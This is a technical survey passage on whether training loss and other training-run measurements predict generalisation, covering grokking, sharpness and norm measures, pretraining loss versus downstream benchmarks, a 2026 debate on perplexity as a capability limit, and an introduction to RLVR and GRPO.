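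They had to redefine both memorisation and generalisation. They counted a training passage as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by scores on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry, after light training to follow instructions. The model memorised different passages at different times, and its benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised many of them. Improvement in mathematics and programming required more memorised passages than improvement in the other two subjects.

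Li and colleagues call this local grokking and say that the global kind, in which most of the data follow one shared pattern, cannot be found in language-model pretraining. Even local grokking does not meet the strict definition, because the training measure is the loss on predicting text, while the test measure is accuracy on a different kind of question. A lag between them bears on the third premise, that the loss tracks the metric of interest, and need not involve overfitting. "Memorised" is also misleading in near single-pass training. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a passage may settle before the model has trained on it, in which case the model is predicting new text well.

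Their most striking plots pair groups of training passages with groups of benchmark questions on similar subjects. In each pair, the training loss levels off and benchmark accuracy jumps later. This pattern is almost inevitable because of how the researchers chose the groups. They grouped passages by the step at which their loss settled, and questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct. Any pair in which the second step comes after the first will show a plateau followed by a jump, even if the passages had nothing to do with the questions.

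The grouping alone does not explain why passages that settled later were associated with longer delays, but ten checkpoints give only a coarse record of timing. During the plateaus, passages with similar content came to use more similar sequences of experts, so the model was still changing. Researchers have also seen test accuracy improve after training accuracy saturates in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a language model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check.

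### How far the argument holds

The clearest cases of grokking and double descent come from unusual training setups. Strict grokking has appeared mainly on small artificial tasks or with greatly enlarged initial weights, and the double descent that Chou and colleagues studied on CIFAR-10 depended on wrong labels. The forecasting results are the main exception, because the only unusual features of that training were a long run and a learning rate that stopped shrinking.

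Some of the conditions that produce grokking and double descent are common in ordinary training. Hardly anyone multiplies the initial weights by six, but small training sets and labeling errors are common, and Stephenson and Lee saw a hump in test error with as few as 2.5% of the labels wrong. Ordinary runs also tend to end early, so they can miss later changes in test performance. The original forecasting models trained for ten epochs at most, so their curves could not have shown a second descent that began after epoch 100.

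The third step would fail even if the first two were sound, because a training curve can be misleading even when neither grokking nor double descent occurs. The CIFAR-10 runs that Hardt and Recht describe all reached perfect training accuracy but differed in test accuracy. The first step does support a narrower piece of advice. If a run has standard initial weights, mostly correct labels and plenty of data, but its test accuracy is stuck near chance, the engineer should look for a fault in the set-up before waiting weeks for it to grok.

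## Predicting generalisation from other measurements of the training run

Besides training loss and accuracy, a run produces weights, gradients and the network's scores on every training example. A training-side measure is any quantity computed from these without held-out labels. The stopping rules that need no validation set use such measures to choose when to stop a single run, and Chou and colleagues used measures of the representation to explain late generalisation. A more ambitious measure would rank finished networks by their generalisation gap. Trainers could then check the first premise, that the gap is small or predictable, and still use every labelled example for training.

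### What the measures compute

The margin of a training example, in this context, is the network's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label. Wide margins suggest that the network did not barely scrape through on its training data. But multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times wider without changing a single prediction. Researchers therefore divide by the size of the weights:

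normalised margin = margin / (norm of layer 1 × … × norm of layer L)

Normalised loss applies the same division to the scores before computing the cross-entropy.

Weight norms treat large weights as a sign of complexity. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It has a similar flaw, because in many networks one can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the output. For two weights of 2 in a chain, the sum of squares jumps from 8 to about 400. The path norm avoids this by multiplying the weights along each route from input to output:

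path norm = √( sum over all paths of the product of the squared weights on the path )

In the two-weight chain it is 4 before and after the change.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. In one version, with w for the weights and δ for random noise drawn separately for each weight,

sharpness = average of [ loss(w + σ × |w| × δ) − loss(w) ] / σ²

σ sets the size of the disturbance, and the factor |w| scales it to each weight. Other versions use the worst disturbance instead of the average one. The idea is that a solution that still performs well after its weights are disturbed does not depend on their exact values, and so has probably stored less detail about individual examples.

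### Training speed

A different kind of measure uses the whole training curve. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, start from a Bayesian model, which spreads its belief over many settings of the weights and updates that belief after each example. By the chain rule of probability, the probability that it gives to all n training labels is

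P(all labels) = P(label 1) × P(label 2 | example 1) × … × P(label n | examples 1 to n − 1)

This is the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian score for comparing models. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(all labels) = sum over i of the loss on example i, after learning only from the examples before it

The summed loss is the area under a training curve. A model that gives three successive labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a marginal likelihood of 0.36 and a summed loss of 1.02. A model that learns more slowly and gives the same labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has a marginal likelihood of 0.21 and a summed loss of 1.56.

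An ordinary network has one setting of the weights at a time, so its losses give only a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Lyle and colleagues prove that the negative summed loss is such a bound on average when the weights are sampled from the posterior at each stage. For linear models and infinitely wide networks, gradient descent from random starting weights can produce suitable samples if training runs to convergence on each successively larger portion of the data.

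Normal training does not work that way, and after the first epoch the network has already seen every example. For this case, Lyle and colleagues conjecture that if an update on one batch also lowers the loss on other batches, the network has learned something the batches share, and its training loss will fall faster. In tests on pictures of clothing, which they call preliminary evidence, networks with a lower summed training loss also had a lower test loss.

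*Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) used the sum of training losses to choose between network designs early in training. Ranking designs by this sum matched their true test performance more closely than ranking them by summed validation losses. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* attributes this kind of advantage to lower noise. The ranking by validation accuracy changed from one epoch to the next, while the ranking by training loss, summed over even one late epoch, was fairly steady. A steady ranking can still be wrong if some designs memorise more than others. The estimator is meant only for designs trained with the same set-up.

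Another objection is to the marginal likelihood itself, which counts losses from before the model had learned much, though these no longer matter once training is over. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 on every example from the start, while model B has a loss of 3 on the first 100 examples and 0.3 afterwards. B will do better on new data, but its summed loss stays higher than A's until they have seen 1,350 examples. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection with several counterexamples and proposes leaving out the early terms. Without the first 100 examples, B has the lower sum from the start. A variant in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* likewise gives more weight to later epochs.

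### A test on 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment several times, and once on house-number photos, training over 10,000 networks in all.

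Every network trained until its cross-entropy was about 0.01. If they had all stopped at the same epoch, the faster ones would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap.

The score for each measure was a rank correlation: the share of pairs of networks that it puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. A measure can do well on this by accident. One that recorded only a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this controlled score, the depth measure drops to 0.11. The last column below converts the controlled scores, ignoring ties:

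| Measure | Controlled score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 | 76% |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 66% |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.292 | 65% |
| Final training loss | 0.147 | 57% |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.121 | 56% |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.052 | 53% |
| Steps taken to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.279 | 36% |
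| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.434 | 28% |

The spectral bound comes from a theorem that limits the generalisation gap, yet networks with a higher bound usually had a smaller gap. Reversing its ranking would put 72% of pairs in the right order, but a trainer would have had no theoretical reason to do that.

For ranking these networks, the best of more than 40 measures was only about as useful as a held-out set of roughly a few hundred labelled images. Jiang and colleagues also scored the true gap after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and got 0.487. Accuracy measured on a small validation set has about that much noise. Its standard error is 2 points with 225 examples if the true accuracy is 90%, and with 400 if it is 80%.

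The result for training steps seems to contradict the work on training speed, since networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps. Looking at each setting separately explains much of the conflict. The correlation was −0.861 when only dropout changed and −0.664 when only batch size did. Dropout slows the fit and also reduces overfitting. When only depth changed, the correlation was +0.440, so slower networks tended to have larger gaps, in line with the work on training speed. Speed may therefore help to compare designs trained with the same settings but mislead when those settings change.

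### Average success and complete failure

A measure can predict generalisation well on average across settings and still always be wrong in one of them. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) checked 24 measures for such failures in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained networks on the same two image collections and varied the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples.

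Each comparison changed one of these, for example from three layers to four, with ten random seeds on each side. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, and recorded how often each measure was wrong about which side had the larger gap. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one comparison.

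That is a severe test, because one bad comparison among many is enough to fail it. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. Some norm-based bounds did not, because the norms grew with the data faster than the bounds allowed for, mostly in small, shallow networks.
- Many measures failed in most comparisons of depth. One sharpness measure worked when depth rose from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
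- Width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference large enough to use. No measure was reliable on those.

The two studies are not directly comparable, since most of the networks in the first used dropout and none in the second did. But in both, the path norm and some sharpness measures did relatively well on average, and spectral measures did badly. If a measure is right about networks with four layers and wrong about those with five, an engineer can't tell this from the measure itself and needs held-out data to find out.

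### Changes that leave test error alone

Test error often barely changes when a trainer switches to a similar optimiser or adjusts the learning rate, so a good measure should barely change either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures fail this requirement. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and plotted the path norm against the number of training examples:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
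|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Stays far smaller, near 0.1, and changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 or more and falls about ten-thousandfold |

The test error was similar in all three cases, but someone who compared the first two runs by path norm would have expected an enormous difference.

A measure based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights, was much less sensitive to the training recipe. But its values were nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed widely.

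Zhang and Louis had better results with a bound that does not use the trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which is another form of marginal likelihood. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. But it measures how well a type of network suits a dataset, and people training networks usually need to know about a particular run. Because the bound does not account for the optimiser or most other training choices, it cannot be used to tell which of two learning rates or checkpoints is better.

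### Sharpness and complexity together

The most encouraging recent results come from using two measures at once. Jiang and colleagues had multiplied or added sharpness and weight norms according to fixed formulas, with moderate success. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formulas threw information away. They compared only pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that one nevertheless had the larger gap:

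contradiction rate = pairs ordered wrongly / pairs in which both measures agree

Their most reliable complexity measure was the function norm, the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average score. It depends only on what the network computes, so rescaling the layers cannot change it. With sharpness measured over large disturbances (σ = 0.5), the contradiction rate was 1.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2.8% for VGG13, another convolutional network, and 9.4% for an image transformer.

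The contradiction rate depended heavily on the size of the disturbance. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, pairing the length of the weight vector with sharpness gave a rate of 49.5% for infinitely small disturbances and 3.4% for large ones. Across a pool of networks of four designs, the same pair with large disturbances was wrong 29.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the function norm.

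No pair of measures worked well for a WideResNet without batch normalisation. Even large-scale sharpness with the function norm was wrong in 31.3% of cases. Cheng and colleagues do not know whether better versions of these two measures would help or whether a third factor is missing.

These rates are much lower than the error rates in the earlier studies, but the task is easier because the method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. The researchers also tried sixteen pairs of measures, whereas an engineer with a new design would have to choose one pair beforehand.

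Another problem is that the gap in this study is a difference in loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues used error rates. The function norm grows with a network's confidence, so it may succeed partly because it reflects overconfidence, which raises test loss even when the error rate stays the same. That would be useful to someone who needs good probabilities, but it would not show which network gives more correct answers.

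### Disagreement between two runs

If unlabelled new data are available, a simpler method is to train two networks on the same examples with different random seeds, run both on the new inputs, and measure the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) that this share was often close to the test error. Because the method needs new inputs, it is not a training-side measure.

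The reason it can work is a short calculation. For a given input, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of all possible runs that choose each label. Two independent runs agree on label k with probability q_k², so

expected disagreement = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among inputs where a fraction q_k of runs choose each label k, label k is right a fraction q_k of the time. A random run then chooses label k and is right with probability q_k², so its expected error is 1 − Σ_k q_k², which is also the expected disagreement between two independently drawn runs. If 90% of runs answer "cat" and 10% "dog", both are 18%.

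Disagreement between runs does not equal their error without calibration. Suppose 90% of a group of pictures show cats, but 98% of runs answer "cat" for each picture. Two runs disagree on 3.9% of these pictures, while the error is 11.6%. In the extreme case, every run has learned from the same misleading training set that white animals are dogs, so all the runs mislabel white cats and never disagree about them.

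Checking calibration requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Calibration measured on old data also may not hold for new inputs from a different source. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence of low error. High disagreement is a clear sign of error, because two runs that give different answers for the same input cannot both be right.

### Warnings while training accuracy is flat

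Ranking finished networks concerns the first premise. A warning signal concerns the second, that the present trend will continue. With training accuracy at 100% and test accuracy near chance, an engineer would like to know whether the network is about to grok. Test accuracy itself may give very little notice. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructs a classifier with fixed features that learns one pattern quickly and another slowly. When the two speeds are far apart,

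length of the jump in accuracy / length of the delay ≈ 0.72 × e^(−0.35 × fast rate / slow rate)

The jump takes about 2% of the delay if one pattern is learned ten times as fast as the other, and less than 0.1% if it is learned twenty times as fast. The expected loss on new data hardly changes during the jump, so a slow decline in held-out loss beforehand may be the more useful sign.

**Loss oscillations.** Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues proposed a much earlier signal in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). In small networks learning mathematical operations, they found that certain slow oscillations in the first few epochs of the learning curve indicated that the network would grok if trained long enough. They measured the oscillations with a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies. The signal appears almost the whole delay before grokking,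 so it would be valuable for choosing settings.

The signal's usefulness in other work depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose that 5% of stuck runs would eventually grok, and that the signal appears in 90% of those and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 stuck runs, it would appear in 45 that grok and 190 that do not, so about four in five alarms would be false. Losses also oscillate for ordinary reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high, and a signal tuned on arithmetic tasks may not distinguish those oscillations from the ones that precede grokking.

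**Curvature.** A network that settles into a flatter region of the loss might be moving towards a better solution, but the curvature of cross-entropy also falls when a network merely becomes more confident. If a single example's margin m equals a single weight, the curvature of its loss is close to e^(−m) when m is large. This curvature drops about a thousandfold as m grows from 3 to 10, although the network's answer stays the same. The better sharpness measures scale the disturbance to the size of the weight, but that still leaves a ninetyfold drop.

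Norms can drift in the same way. After their ResNet-50 had fitted all its training labels, Zhang and Louis saw the path norm fall slowly under gradient descent with momentum and rise under Adam at the same learning rate, while test error stayed in a similar range. A warning triggered by any change in the path norm would have gone off in both runs.

**Weight spectra.** Another proposed predictor of test performance uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In many trained networks, the largest eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with frequency proportional to (eigenvalue)^(−α). According to the theory behind this measure, α is between 2 and 6 in a well-trained layer, above 6 in an undertrained one and below 2 in one that has memorised its data.

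Prakash and Martin applied it in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) to a small fully connected network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for about ten million steps. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, and collapsed much later. Training accuracy stayed perfect, so it gave no sign of the collapse. The paper calls the collapse anti-grokking and reports that α was below 2 during it. Unlike ungrokking, it happened without any change to the training data.

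The wider claims for α have fared badly. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, to an average test accuracy of 96.8%. They then changed one layer at a time:

- Returning one of the third to fifth layers to its starting weights cost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, but often pushed α far above 6.
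- Giving a layer new random weights reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. The values of α were spread over much the same range as before.

Replacing single layers of larger image and language models with random weights gave similar results, and the correlations between α and performance were close to zero. In another experiment on digits, the researchers held every layer's α fixed during training. Networks with α between 18 and 20 were about as accurate as networks with α between 2 and 6.

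This rules out α as a general measure of test accuracy, but it is weaker evidence against using α as a warning sign within a run. A layer returned to its starting weights is untrained, so its high α is accurate, but the network did not need that layer's training. The results for low α were more favourable to the measure. Networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues started with α between 1 and 3 failed to generalise, though such layers pass on so little information that the networks may have failed to learn at all. Whether a fall below 2 reliably predicts a collapse has yet to be tested on other tasks and on runs that do not collapse.

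### What no training measurement can settle

Amir also proves a limit that no improvement in these measures can overcome. The proof needs only a model with two weights, whose score for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With numbers filled in for illustration, train it on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets of 3 and 4. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce half the summed squared error. At time t,

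weights = (3, 4) × (1 − e^(−t))

training loss = 12.5 × e^(−2t)

The loss falls below 0.01 at about t = 3.6. Now use the sign of the score to classify two new points, both of which have a positive label:

| Evaluation point | Score at time t | Accuracy at any time after the start |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 × (1 − e^(−t)) | 1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 × (1 − e^(−t)) | 0 |

Suppose one evaluation distribution always produces the first point and another always produces the second. The training run is the same in both cases, including every weight and gradient at every moment. Any forecast computed from the run must therefore be the same for both distributions, and so wrong for at least one. This also applies to forecasts of when a network will generalise, because the model is already right under the first distribution when its training loss becomes small, but is never right under the second.

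Even a complete record of the training run would not be enough to predict performance on the evaluation data. A forecast also needs either a sample of those data or an assumption that connects the training data to them. The theorem therefore shows that any forecast based on training alone requires the fourth premise, that the two kinds of data resemble each other.

Amir's argument shows much less when training and test examples are independent draws from one source. In Amir's example, neither of the two evaluation distributions could have produced the training inputs, and no model of this form could classify both points correctly. When the examples do share a source, the training set carries information about new examples, and Amir does not show that a measure must fail to extract it. The random-label experiments show that training accuracy alone is not enough even then. But a bound computed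 only from training data rose as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, so it did distinguish easier labels from harder ones.

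## Pretraining loss and performance on downstream tasks

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. People then use it for downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs. Developers usually compare pretraining runs by their held-out loss, or by their training loss, which is nearly the same in a single pass over fresh text. To conclude that the run with the lower loss will do better on downstream tasks, they must assume that the loss tracks the metric of interest and that the evaluation data resemble the training data.

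### Many runs on one curve

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) give good evidence for relying on the loss. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from Dolma-3, a public collection. Some models trained on each document once, others trained on the same documents many times, and a third group also trained on paraphrases, which another language model had written in styles such as question lists and tables. The original text ranged from 30 million to 30 billion tokens, and the repeats or paraphrases added as many as 120 billion more.

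The researchers plotted benchmark results against validation loss, in bits per byte. The runs fell on a single curve, regardless of model size and whether the extra text was repeated or paraphrased. Knowing how a run reached its validation loss would therefore add little to a prediction of its benchmark results.

They used two kinds of benchmark score:

- **Loss on the reference answer.** Models this small get almost nothing right on tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so accuracy would hide their progress. The researchers instead measured the bits per byte that a model assigns to the correct answer, given the question.
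- **Accuracy.** They averaged accuracy over five easier tests, including LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) and SQuAD (reading comprehension).

The first score is itself a cross-entropy, so it mainly tests the fourth premise, because the text changes from web text to exam answers. The second score also tests the third premise, and it too gave a single curve.

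Qin and colleagues plot this result but don't quantify how far the runs scatter around the curve. All the models had the same basic design and optimiser, and the researchers tested the pretrained models without fine-tuning them. They also chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, so the plot cannot show what happens when a different choice raises the loss but improves the model in some other way.

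### Higher loss, better fine-tuned model

Weight decay can have just this effect, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained several versions of each model that differed only in weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six collections of questions with step-by-step solutions, in subjects including mathematics and medicine. For four of the five groups of models, the setting with the lowest validation loss was not the one that gave the best fine-tuned model:

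| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest validation loss | Weight decay with the best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The agreement in the 4-billion-parameter group is weak evidence for the loss, because the researchers tried only three values there (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

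Validation loss and performance after fine-tuning conflict most clearly in the group with the longest training. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the validation losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, so perplexity was about 10% higher at 1.0 than at 0.1. Yet both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one with 0.1.

Before fine-tuning, these three models ranked in the order their losses predicted, with average accuracies of 61%, 60% and 56% on five tests of language understanding and common sense. Loss was therefore a fair predictor of the models' performance before fine-tuning but a poor predictor of their performance afterward. The tests before and after fine-tuning covered different tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

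Han and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for fine-tuning on two of the datasets, and stronger weight decay in pretraining still led to better results. They suggest that stronger weight decay organises a model's internal representations in a way that makes new tasks easier to learn. Simple linear classifiers could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the representations of models with stronger weight decay, which supports this explanation but is only a correlation.

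Overall, models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning, although no group had more than ten models. The researchers also warn that in very large models, or after much longer training, a markedly lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

### Deep and wide networks

A comparison of network shapes gives weaker evidence against the loss. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. One had 512 narrow layers and the other had 128 layers of twice the width. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, but its average score over 14 benchmarks was no better:

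| Measure | Deep model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Higher | Lower |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 64.9 | 65.9 |

The loss predicted a difference between the two models, but their benchmark averages are practically tied. The wide model was ahead on eight of the 14 benchmarks, including the two that most resemble predicting text. The deep model was ahead on mathematics and exam questions.

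An average over all tokens can hide such a trade-off. Suppose 1% of a corpus is mathematics. If one model's loss is 0.5 higher than another's on mathematics but 0.02 lower on everything else, its overall loss is still about 0.015 lower. Ranking by overall loss would therefore favour the model that is much worse at mathematics. Chen and Wei do not break their losses down by subject, so this is only a possible explanation for their result.

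They also compared a standard deep network with their own design, KEEL, which changes how each layer's output combines with its input. At a low learning rate, the standard network had a slightly lower training loss but also a lower average score (49.5, compared with 50.5 for KEEL). The one-point difference may be partly chance. When both designs trained on 40 billion tokens of educational web text with better-tuned learning rates, KEEL had both the lower loss and the higher average score.

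### Falling loss and worse transfer within a run

The loss can also mislead when the design stays the same and only the length of training changes. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) studies models that learn from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Pretraining hides half of the patches in a recording and trains the model to predict a code that summarises each hidden patch. The paper fine-tunes saved checkpoints on 23 tasks, such as identifying sleep stages and emotions, and scores them by balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

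Atom-L, a model with 46 million parameters, trained on about 50,000 hours of recordings. Between epochs 29 and 49, its pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average score after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's average score dropped by about two points while its pretraining loss kept falling, and it did worse on 16 of the 23 tasks.

These declines are less conclusive for two reasons. The researchers picked epoch 29 because it had the highest score, so that score may have been partly luck, and later scores would then tend to be lower. If each task were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least 16 of 23 would get worse about 5% of the time. The loss was also measured on training data that the model had seen many times, so it may have fallen because the model memorised the data. If so, the first premise did not hold, and the third may have been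 true.

An experiment with chemical language models removes the second of these doubts. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models to fill in missing symbols in the written formulas of molecules. They compared validation loss with performance on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. For 17 checkpoints of a model with 4.9 million parameters, they tried both fine-tuning and a linear probe, which leaves the model frozen.

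Validation loss fell throughout the four passes over the data, but performance after fine-tuning soon levelled off, and linear-probe performance tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower loss went with a worse linear-probe result. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass, so repeated data cannot explain why it stopped improving.

The researchers also measured the pretraining loss on the molecules used in the downstream tasks, and it fell too. The model was therefore getting better at predicting the symbols in those molecules while its representations became less useful for predicting their properties. The third premise clearly fails here, and a difference between the pretraining and downstream molecules does not explain the failure.

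Larger chemical models, by contrast, usually had both lower loss and better downstream performance. Increasing the size of the EEG models from 5.8 million to 369 million parameters also raised their average fine-tuned score on all three collections of recordings, by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

### When the loss ranks models correctly

The loss can fail to predict downstream performance even within one training recipe. For the EEG and chemical models, it failed to rank checkpoints from a single run, although the single curve of Qin and colleagues and the deep and wide networks fit a pattern in which the loss fails only between recipes. How the models differ seems to matter more than whether they share a recipe. A larger model, or one trained on more fresh text, often improves at many things at once, and the loss reflects this. A change in network shape, weight decay or training time can lower the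 loss without helping with the task, or can make the model harder to adapt.

How reliably loss ranks two runs also depends on how far apart their losses are. Suppose that accuracy rises by 5 points each time the loss falls by 0.1, with normally distributed scatter around that line that has a standard deviation of 1 point. If two runs differ in loss by 0.2, their expected difference in accuracy is 10 points, and the run with the lower loss will almost always be more accurate. If they differ by only 0.01, the expected difference is half a point, and the run with the lower loss will be more accurate only 64% of the time. On a plot that covers a wide range of losses, all these runs would seem to lie on one curve. Loss can therefore forecast roughly how capable a model will be without showing which of two similar runs is better.

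In the weight-decay results, a model with a pretraining loss almost 0.1 higher did better after fine-tuning, which scatter cannot easily explain. The final score also depended on how readily the model learned, which pretraining loss does not measure. A curve relating loss to benchmark scores before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

A relationship between pretraining loss and downstream performance that has held so far may not hold in a new project. Sagawa and Kojima cite a meta-analysis of language models, which found that downstream performance scales predictably only under limited conditions and that small changes in the experimental setting can break the pattern.

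### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In November 2026, the link between loss and capability became part of a debate about AI safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He argues that most modern AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data.

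He also calls such a predictor a compressor. With suitable coding, a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model with lower loss can therefore store the same text in less space.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76. The chief scientist proposed that each company agree not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman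 and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called for agreed limits on AI capability, with safeguards before each further step.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

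One objection to limiting pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The Rupture Brief reports figures from Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Under a limit on loss alone, the two models would count as equal. Kaplan expects such a limit would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he says may be more dangerous. The proposal partly allows for this objection, since Kaplan describes its limits as based on loss together with other measurements.

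Each company also measures the loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. The same model would get a lower loss on repetitive code than on varied code, because repetitive code is easier to predict. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the loss per token. If two models give a passage the same total loss of 300, but one divides it into 400 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.75 and 1.00. That difference is larger than OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

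Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the effect of differences in tokenization, but the companies would still need the same test text. If the text were public, it could end up in the training data and make the loss too low. If it were private, outsiders couldn't check the results. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of progress. He quotes a commentator who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting limits but prefers it to the amount of compute used in training. Much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which lowers the loss without increasing the amount of compute.

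## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or does a particular job. One form of this post-training, supervised fine-tuning, applies the next-token loss of pretraining to a set of worked answers, which can number from a few hundred to millions. Training often lasts several epochs, so from the second epoch on, the training loss is a biased estimate of test loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem.

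A step of GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, for example eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

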